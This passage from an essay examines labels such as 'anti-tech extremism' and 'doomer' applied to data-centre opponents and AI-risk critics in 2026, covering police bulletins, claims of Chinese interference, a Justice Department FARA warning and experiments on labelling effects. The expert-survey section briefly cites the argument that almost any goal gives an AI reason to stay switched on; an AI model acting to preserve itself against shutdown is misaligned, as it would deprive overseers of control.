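If one adult in a million is a potential attacker, the rate among opponents of data centres is 1.4 in a million. Going to a protest is less common than disliking a data centre, so it gives an officer slightly more information. But a warning sign isn't much use by itself unless it is many thousands of times more common among attackers than among everyone else.

### The civil-liberties objection

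Lawyers who object to the category accept that police should investigate arson, but complain that lawful activity gets into the files alongside it. Spencer Reynolds of the NAACP Legal Defense Fund told reporters that intelligence analysts have a history of treating protest, or "simply having strong opinions", as a first step to violence. Reynolds also called suspicious activity reports "incredibly unreliable", because officers can file them about vague or innocent behaviour and see in it whatever they expect.

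People have reason to worry about fusion centres, which have previously warned police about Black Lives Matter protesters and opponents of oil pipelines. In 2010 Pennsylvania's governor, Ed Rendell, apologised after the state's homeland security office paid a private firm for alarming reports on groups that included campaigners against fracking. 404 Media also found fusion centre analysts trying to connect people who had destroyed licence plate cameras from the company Flock with activists who used political means to oppose mass surveillance.

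Paul Hetznecker, a civil rights lawyer in Philadelphia, feared that such scrutiny would "chill the appropriate dialogue" about what data centres do to a community. That is plausible, since people may not complain about a bill if they learn that such complaints can end up in an intelligence bulletin. This effect would be hard to detect, for the same reason that self-censorship among safety researchers is.

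Hillman and Couldry object that the category groups together unrelated grievances. In one example, which Gizmodo mentions, investigators have linked associates of Jack LaSota, a blogger who had fallen out with much of the AI safety camp, to several killings. The victims include a landlord and a border patrol agent, neither of whom had anything to do with building AI. A retired couple who don't want a noisy data centre behind their garden have little in common with either LaSota's associates or the white supremacists in the Philadelphia bulletin. An official who labels them all "anti-tech" has a longer list of extremists but less idea of what any of them wants, which for the couple might be better sound insulation.

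Companies may be adding to the danger. Combs (2026), in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, reports the view that describing AI as both inevitable and disruptive can make people desperate. Desperation doesn't excuse throwing a petrol bomb. But if that view is right, watching protesters more closely won't help much, while giving them a real chance to stop or change a project might.

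### Who opposes data centres

The Gallup poll makes it hard to describe opponents of data centres as a fringe. In the poll, 71% of respondents opposed one in their area, and 48% of all respondents were strongly opposed. PJ Media's *Law Enforcement Is Warning of 'Anti-Tech Extremism'* (2026) notes that about a quarter were in favour, 7% strongly. The conservative outlet found it troubling that the hostility was largely bipartisan. Hampton's *Trump brands AI skeptics 'traitors' as his DOJ threatens prison* (2026) reports that 63% of Republicans were opposed.

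Hundreds of local groups have fought proposed data centres, and police have reportedly arrested people at public meetings in several states, including California and New Jersey. Opponents usually complain about higher electricity bills, heavy water use and noise from cooling systems, none of which requires any view about AI. Someone who uses a chatbot every day can still object to paying more for electricity so that a company can run it. Gallup's question was also about having a data centre nearby rather than about AI itself.

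The case for building data centres follows Juma's argument that people who lose from an innovation organise while those who benefit do not, so a country that lets every neighbourhood refuse may end up with too few. Trump has also promised local gains, calling the jobs and taxes "enormous" (Bedayn, Levy and Bauer, 2026, *Trump oblivious to voter fury about data centers*). Residents can check that promise against the proposal for their town, and many have concluded that the local benefits are small.

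### Is China behind it?

In June 2026 some Republicans and AI lobbyists offered foreign interference as another explanation for the opposition. On 4 June leading Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee blamed China for a campaign against American data centres, and asked the FBI and the White House for a briefing. Days later Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked the Justice Department to investigate a network "led by the Chinese Communist Party". Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) reports that Chuck Flint, whose Coalition for Affordability & Prosperity opposes regulating data centres, also asked for an investigation into foreign attempts at "decelerating the construction" of them.

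President Trump initially rejected the idea that China was behind the opposition to data centres. When asked about it on 4 June, he said of the Chinese that "they do things to us, and we do things to them", according to Washington Examiner's *Trump denies China is funding data center opposition movement in US* (2026).

The people making the claim offered three main pieces of evidence. Cotton pointed to Neville Roy Singham, an American technology millionaire who lives in Shanghai and funds left-wing nonprofits in the United States. He said that these groups had spent years attacking American AI infrastructure and that the Chinese government was their "ultimate paymaster" (Klippenstein, 2026, *Feds Target AI Critics As “Foreign Agents”*). In late August the social network X said it had found a large network of Chinese bots spreading messages against data centres. Gizmodo pointed out that X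 itself depends on huge data centres.

The third claim came from the television investor Kevin O'Leary, the main backer of a planned data centre in Utah, who said Chinese interests were behind the protests against it. *From the Trump administration to Kevin O’Leary, there’s a new narrative* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes how widely the idea had spread by 10 June. O'Leary later conceded that he had "no evidence". Two groups he had named sued him and Fox for defamation.

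The first two claims could be true. Governments do use fake accounts to inflame arguments in other countries, and Congress has good reason to find out who pays for political groups. But neither claim explains the polls without evidence that the bots or the nonprofits changed many people's minds, including those of most Republicans, who are an unlikely audience for Singham's left-wing groups. Raw Story's *Gaslighting 101* reports little evidence that foreigners are running the local campaigns, and says the accusation has made opponents more determined.

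Some of the confusion comes from treating China's benefit from the protests as evidence that China controls them. David Sacks complained in July, after a Chinese model topped a coding ranking, that banning data centres "is how you lose the AI race". He may be right that China gains when Americans build less, but it would gain just as much if every objector were a patriotic American worried about the water supply.

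### September 2026

By the end of the summer Trump had changed his mind about China. On 31 August he wrote that communities should refuse data centres only if they wanted to end up "backwards and poor", and that China "could not be happier" with the movement against data centres, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says communities that don’t build data centers will be ‘backwards’*. X's announcement the week before that it had found Chinese bots may have influenced him, as may the midterm elections, which were nine weeks away.

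A different argument about AI became front-page news on 8 September. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic, saying that neither company was acting responsibly. He wrote on X that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research and was not resigning, replied that Coxon was correct. In "AISN #81" (September 2026), the Center for AI Safety reported that Hubinger put the risk of extinction above 10% within a decade, though he considered current models low-risk.

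Coxon's post had more than 150 million views within two days, Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asked why this warning had spread when many similar ones had not. It probably spread partly because the usual suspicions didn't fit Coxon. He wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt", and Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reported what leaving had cost him. That summer's security incidents had also made the danger easier to imagine.

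Coxon also rejected the label. He told Axios that "the word doom is kind of silly" when serious leaders in the industry had said publicly that AI might cause human extinction. Forlini criticized Coxon for frightening people without telling them what to do, which is a better criticism than the label.

On 14 September, Trump posted that there was "a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers" and that only China was happy about it. He told "Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers" to beware. In another post that day, he described people who say that AI will destroy the world and that data centres are bad for a neighbourhood as "Revolutionaries for a Bad and Evil Cause". He combined two groups with little in common. Coxon had worked for companies that fill data centres with chips, and most people who fight a data centre are worried about its local effects rather than extinction.

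The Justice Department issued a public warning two days later, on 16 September. It reminded "both citizens and noncitizens" that anyone who acts as an agent of a foreign power in public activities, including demonstrations meant to further that power's "propaganda or other goals", must register with the government. Those who don't can face up to five years in prison. The warning did not mention AI, data centres or any particular protest, person or group. The department also said that it protects people's right to express their opinions publicly.

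On 19 September, Trump wrote that his administration would look for "BAD" actors in AI and could use the "already existing Criminal and Civil Justice System" to do it.

### What the warning threatened

Klippenstein concluded that the department was threatening AI's critics. He wrote that anyone who publicly furthers a foreign power's goals would have to notify the government, but he left out the most important condition, which is that the person must be acting as that power's agent. Someone who opposes a data centre for their own reasons is not an agent of China, even if China welcomes their opposition.

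The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) is still broad enough to worry campaigners. The law firm Wiley explains in *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents* (2026) that it covers work for foreign companies and private individuals as well as for governments. A mere request from abroad can be enough to make someone an agent. A small environmental group that takes money from a foreign donor and organises a protest at the donor's suggestion might need a lawyer to find out whether it has to register.

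The evidence that the department had AI in mind is circumstantial. The best of it is Cotton's June letter complaining that nobody in the alleged network against data centres had faced charges under FARA. Three months later, two days after the president had called the same movement a conspiracy, the department issued a warning about FARA that mentioned demonstrations. Aaron and Hickey (2026) called the announcement unusual in a legal podcast, *What's Behind the Justice Department's FARA Announcement?* It was also a change of direction, because in February 2025 Pam Bondi, then attorney general, had told prosecutors to bring criminal charges under these laws only for conduct that resembled traditional espionage.

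However, Americans protest about many things that interest foreign governments, and the department could have meant any of them. Wiley's lawyers told their clients that more enforcement might be coming but did not connect the warning with AI.

*Trump Administration Linking Its Domestic Enemies to Foreign Terrorists* (Patel, 2026), published on the same day as the warning, described a similar danger in counterterrorism. Officials who falsely claim that Americans have ties to international terrorism may be able to use powers against them that were intended for groups such as Islamic State. A claim of foreign ties can therefore change what the government is allowed to do, as well as embarrass a critic.

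### The public and the police

Trump's insults don't seem to have persuaded many voters. Axios' *Let data reign* (2026) reported "rare frustration and confusion" over the August post even among his own followers, and Republican candidates had been trying to avoid the subject. *Trump calls data center opponents 'backwards and poor'* (Gioino, 2026) reported that his party wanted nothing to do with it. Vice President Vance, asked about the post the same day, said that companies should put power back into the grid and that data centres would then not be very controversial. He was conceding a point to the people Trump had just insulted, since electricity was one of their main complaints. Two months later, "Data Center Darline" lost in South Carolina.

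The Gallup poll came out before Trump's posts, so it can't measure their effect, but it suggests why they failed. People find it easier to believe that "doomers" are strange when they have never met one, but most Americans who heard opponents of data centres called backward or treacherous were opponents themselves. Coxon's warning didn't fade either, and the bill to ban superintelligent AI reached Congress the same month.

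"Anti-tech extremism" can't be said to have failed with the public in the same way, because the officers who used the term were writing for other officers, who can act on it without first winning an argument. Analysts in Philadelphia were collecting posts about data centres nine months before Trump called anyone a traitor. The US Capitol Police, who protect Congress, also warned of possible violence over data centres. By September, senators and congressmen had asked for investigations, and the Justice Department had issued a warning that protesters could reasonably think was aimed at them.

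It is unclear how much of this the label caused. Fusion centres watched pipeline protesters without calling them anti-tech, and would probably have watched these protesters under some other heading. The White House had also told agencies to look harder at movements it considers hostile to capitalism or to American institutions, and the attacks of April 2026 would have worried any police force. The label most likely affected who was included. A category called "threats to data centres" would have covered the shooting in Indianapolis but given analysts less reason to include budget meetings. No prosecution of a data-centre protester as a foreign agent had come to light by early December, so officials have so far mostly changed whom they watch.

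The British state in 1812 was far more brutal, but its new law targeted only frame-breaking, and a Commons committee heard the knitters' complaints the same spring. The Philadelphia analysts knew of no plan to attack any data centre in their area, but they listed complaints about electricity bills as a warning sign.

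## Experiments on whether labels change belief

No published experiment seems to have tested whether people believe a warning about AI less when someone calls its author a "Luddite", a "doomer" or a "decel". Psychologists and sociologists have tested similar attacks, and their results seem to conflict. Calling an allegation a conspiracy theory barely changed whether people believed it, but mentioning that a scientist had worked for an interested company reduced belief in the scientist's findings about as much as pointing out a flaw in the research.

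Researchers usually give the difference between two groups in standard deviations, so they can compare results measured on different scales. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

### Labels on claims

Wood (2016), in *Some Dare Call It Conspiracy*, asked 150 Americans to rate how likely 20 claims were to be true. One of the true claims was that the government had run mind-control experiments on its own citizens. Some participants saw each claim labeled an "idea", and the others saw it labeled a "conspiracy theory". The 15 speculative claims had the same average likelihood rating, 2.46 out of 5, under both labels.

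Participants may already have had opinions about the claims in the first experiment, so Wood invented a scandal for the second. He showed 802 Americans a mock news article in which Canada's governing party denied using public money to win an election. The headline mentioned either "Corruption Allegations" or "Conspiracy Theories". Average endorsement of the accusations was 4.89 out of 7 among participants who saw "Corruption Allegations" and 4.81 among those who saw "Conspiracy Theories". The difference, 0.07 standard deviations, was too small to distinguish from chance.

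Wood had planned the experiment to detect an effect of 0.2, so it can't rule out an effect half that size. About a fifth of the participants got a simple question about the article wrong, and among the rest the difference was 0.11. This is good evidence that one word in a headline has at most a small effect.

A more insulting label may have a larger effect on belief. In a later survey of 1,000 American adults about the Kennedy assassination, belief in a plot was about half a standard deviation lower when the question dismissed the idea as "unjustified" and "just another conspiracy theory". But these participants had to disagree with the question to show that they believed in a plot, and people tend to agree with survey statements. On average, one group leaned towards agreeing that there was a plot, and another leaned towards agreeing that the plot was just another conspiracy theory. The reversed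 wording probably caused at least some of the difference.

Wood suggests that films have made conspiracies exciting, and that politicians have weakened the phrase "conspiracy theory" by using it for ordinary suspicions. Participants may also have decided that a story about campaign money was "just politics as usual". This last explanation applies best to AI. Someone who reads a sober warning about cyberattacks may conclude that the writer doesn't sound like a doomer, even if others use that label.

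The label "conspiracy theory" may also make people less willing to voice a belief, even though it doesn't seem to weaken the belief, according to *Call it a conspiracy*, a study of how people recognise conspiracy theories. *Online communication as a window to conspiracist worldviews* found that commenters avoided applying the term to their own views and often argued when others did. Coxon similarly objected to a label when he called the word "doom" silly. Wood's participants answered anonymously, so they had no reason to worry about what others would think of them.

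People may also label an idea because they already find it hard to believe. According to PsyPost, the psychologist Karen Douglas and her team ran four studies to examine whether this is true of the label "conspiracy theory". If people use "doomer" this way, the label mostly shows listeners which speakers have already rejected the warning.

### Attacks on people

"Doomer" describes a person, and Wood suspected that people think worse of conspiracy theorists than of conspiracy theories. *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* (Barnes, Johnston and colleagues, 2018) tested whether attacks on scientists change how people rate their claims, first with 439 American students and then with 199 other adults. Each participant rated 12 unfamiliar or invented scientific claims, mixed in with others meant to disguise the study's purpose. Six of the 12 came with a sentence attacking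 the research or the researcher.

One claim was that a chemical in a foot powder reduces the risk of some cancers. Depending on the version, participants might read that the scientist had no control group, that the manufacturer had paid the scientist as a consultant for years, or that colleagues considered the scientist "a sloppy researcher". The table shows how much each kind of attack reduced support, in standard deviations.

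| Attack | Students | Other adults |
|---|---|---|
| The study has a serious flaw | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| The scientist fabricated data in this research | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| The scientist fabricated data in an earlier paper | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| The scientist has a financial interest | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| The scientist's degree is from a weak university | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Colleagues consider the scientist sloppy | 0.11 | 0.08 |

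Attacks on honesty or motives were about as effective as criticism of the research, while attacks on competence had little effect. Barnes and colleagues could not distinguish the effects in the last two rows from zero, although the two results for "sloppy" together suggest a real effect of about 0.1.

"Doomer" mainly questions someone's judgement, so it probably belongs near the bottom of this table. Sacks's charge that Anthropic uses fear to capture regulation belongs near the entry for financial interest. On this evidence, that charge should harm Anthropic more than the label "doomer" does.

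The comparison is limited because participants knew almost nothing about the subject and read each attack as a fact about a stranger. Sacks's listeners hear an accusation from an interested party, and many already have opinions about AI companies. The participants also weren't necessarily being fooled, since a financial interest is a sensible reason for caution when you can't check a claim yourself.

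In a more recent experiment, reported in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic policy misconception they held. Some of them read a short message saying that the chatbot was biased against their party, which made it 28% less persuasive. The chatbot kept nearly three-quarters of its influence, but the result still suggests that "doomer" could damage credibility more when a president says it, because the audience also learns which side the doomer is supposed to be on, a signal that Wood's headlines did not contain.

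### Activists people would rather not join

In 2013 Nadia Bashir and colleagues published five studies of how people see campaigners. *Activists have an image problem, say social psychologists* (Jarrett, 2014) reports that Americans and Canadians pictured a typical feminist or environmentalist as militant, eccentric and unhygienic. In one study, students read about a feminist who either went to rallies or raised money at social events, then read an article she had supposedly written about the obstacles women face. Students who read about the rally-goer were less inclined to act for women's rights than those who read about the fundraiser.

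In another study, 140 Americans were less willing to change their own behaviour when the advice came from a typical environmental activist than when it came from an untypical one or from someone not described in either way. Pacific Standard summed up the problem as people not wanting "to be associated with environmentalists".

With 140 people in three groups, a study can reliably detect only effects of about 0.6 standard deviations or more. Small studies that find an effect tend to overestimate it, so the true effect may be much smaller. Bashir and colleagues also varied what the activist did and let participants supply the stereotype, so they didn't test a label. Their results are most relevant to recruitment, because someone might agree with everything in a PauseAI leaflet and still not want to associate with the person handing it out.

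Unpopular activists can help more moderate ones. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, ran two online experiments with 2,772 people in total. In the first, participants read about an animal rights group that either held peaceful marches or blocked traffic and threw blood and entrails over meat trucks. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group. The second experiment did much the same with climate groups. In both, the moderate group got about 0.14 standard deviations more support when the other group had used radical tactics. In the first experiment, the radical group itself got about half a standard deviation less support than when it marched peacefully.

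By contrast, a group with the radical aim of ending all human use of animals didn't clearly increase support for the moderates, though it was much less popular than a group that wanted better farms. Most people who want to ban superintelligent AI have radical aims but use very mild tactics, such as signing letters. These results suggest they would do little to make Amodei's slower pace look like a reasonable middle position.

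Simpson and colleagues also warn that their design may favour such contrasts, because participants read about two separate groups within minutes of each other. Opponents can try to undo the contrast by linking the moderates to the radicals, as happens when both are placed in the category "anti-tech extremism".

Later research supports the main finding but makes it look less dependable. Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, in *The Radical Flank*, ran experiments with 485 people on a British campus protest and 455 on an American campaign against fracking. Moderates gained support overall, but in one of the two experiments the main result was that the radicals lost support. *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* covers 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 reader comments. When coverage of radical protests increased, support for the moderate group Fridays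 for Future temporarily rose in comments at left-leaning outlets and temporarily fell in comments at right-leaning ones.

Much of the apparent conflict between these experiments comes from differences in what they changed or measured. Wood changed a word and asked about belief, Barnes and colleagues added damaging information, and Bashir and colleagues asked what people would do. Simpson and colleagues measured support for a group that nobody had attacked. A label could easily leave belief unchanged, make an advocate less attractive and slightly help that advocate's more moderate allies, all at once.

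### Shame for using AI

People also look down on others for using AI. Sarkar (2025), in *AI Could Have Written This*, calls this "AI shaming". It includes criticising someone who used AI, accusing someone who may not have, and insulting human work by comparing it to a chatbot's.

Sarkar treats AI shaming as boundary-work in Gieryn's sense. He argues that writers, academics and other professionals defend the boundary by calling AI-assisted work inauthentic or immoral, because AI now gives people without their education the skills they spent years acquiring. He compares this to Henry VIII forbidding anyone below the rank of knight to wear crimson velvet, a kind of rule that becomes necessary only when people of lower rank can afford the velvet.

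The theory explains why the objections are so often about who deserves credit, but it is hard to test. Sarkar relies on examples he chose, and says that the people doing the shaming may not be aware of their motive. An illustrator's social class has no bearing on whether she is right that a company copied her drawings. Sarkar accepts that many objections to AI may be valid, and warns that his charge of classism could be used to dismiss them. The label "classist" would then be used in the same way as "Luddite."

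He cites an experiment by Kadoma and colleagues in which participants were less likely to hire freelancers they suspected of using AI. They were more suspicious of men than of women, and of people whose profiles appeared East Asian than of white Americans. But the suspicion may not have caused the rejections, since participants who disliked a piece of writing could have both blamed AI for it and turned the writer down.

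In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) avoided that problem by assigning the label themselves. They showed a representative sample of 3,861 people in Britain a news article about a proposed policy. Readers who saw an AI label thought the article less accurate and were less interested in the policy, but they supported it just as much. An anti-progress label might work the same way, lowering trust in the person who gives a warning without changing views on what governments should do about AI.

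### Surveys of experts and the public

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts about their views and their knowledge of safety research. Only 21% knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. The term refers to the safety camp's argument that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to stay switched on. Experts who knew it better were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), accounting for about 5% of the variation in their answers.

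Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. Worried people may also read more about what worries them. The sample included safety researchers, who know the terms from their work. Only about 10% of those invited took part.

Each participant also read one of four randomly assigned texts, including an excerpt from Bill Joy's essay and a news article that didn't mention extinction. None clearly changed anyone's mind, but only 87 people reached this part, about 22 per text, so even a fairly large difference between the texts could have gone unnoticed.

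Field mentions name-calling such as "doomer" as a sign that the debate has turned tribal, but the survey didn't test whether it affects experts. One result suggests that many experts think warnings about catastrophic risk are exaggerated but don't accept the labels' implication that people who give them are against progress. Although 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, only 17% agreed that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time.

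Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, a view that could get someone called a "decel". AP-NORC published a poll in October 2026 titled *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% held this view in February, while 2% said "too slowly". YouGov (2026) found that majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans said "too quickly".

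The labels haven't prevented this opinion from becoming common, but the polls can't show whether it would be more common without them, because there is no comparable country where people don't use labels like "doomer". The polls also don't show whether people who give this answer to a pollster would repeat it to their boss.

### A direct test

The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run. Participants would read the same short warning about AI, attributed at random to either "an AI researcher" or "an AI doomer", and then rate how likely it was to be true.

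The effect would probably be small. In a survey experiment from March 2024, UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports, telling people that AI might threaten jobs as early as 2026 didn't make them much more worried than a date of 2060. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about catastrophe did raise concern, but they changed the message itself, and a label changes only the messenger. A sensible target is therefore 0.1 standard deviations, or about three points on a typical 100-point scale. The number of people needed in each group is

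2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.1² ≈ 1,570

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. Two groups would together need about 3,140 people, nearly four times as many as Wood's larger experiment. If the groups showed no difference, the margin of error would be about 0.07, small enough to rule out an effect of 0.1.

Some participants won't notice the label. If a fifth of them miss it, an average effect of 0.1 among the others shrinks to 0.08 across the whole sample, and each group needs about 2,450 people to detect it.

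Another flaw in the simple version is that "researcher" is a credential, so a difference between the groups could mean that the credential helped rather than that the insult hurt. Two more groups would separate these effects, one given no description of the speaker and one given "an AI researcher whom critics call a doomer". The second is also closest to real life, where people usually hear the label from an opponent. The experiment should measure trust in the speaker and willingness to sign a petition separately, since the earlier studies suggest that a label could affect these more than belief.

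### Officials and funders

Even a perfect version of this experiment would provide little evidence about the people who write laws and award grants, partly because there are too few of them. If all 535 members of Congress took part, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 0.24 standard deviations or larger. Also, few members would answer personally.

Officials also make decisions that other people can see. An official may privately find a warning convincing and still avoid the person who gave it, because a photograph of the two together would be awkward. An anonymous survey removes that pressure. Researchers could measure it by telling a random half of the officials surveyed that their answers will be published, then checking whether the label affects that half's answers more.

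In an experiment on funders, 157 reviewers could each score 20 proposals, with "doomer" appearing at random in the background notes on half of the applicants. This would produce 3,140 ratings, as many as the public experiment. The proposals would have to be fictional, since no real applicant should lose a grant because of an experiment. Reviewers who know that no money is at stake may be more generous than usual, or more careful to look fair.

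American state legislators are a better group to study, because there are more than 7,000 of them and the states have passed most of the country's AI safety laws. A campaign group already planning to send them all a briefing could truthfully add to half the copies that critics call the briefing's author a doomer, then compare how many offices in each half ask for a meeting. If 10% normally do, the experiment could detect a fall to about 8%. It would be harder to find out whether the lost meetings would have changed any votes.
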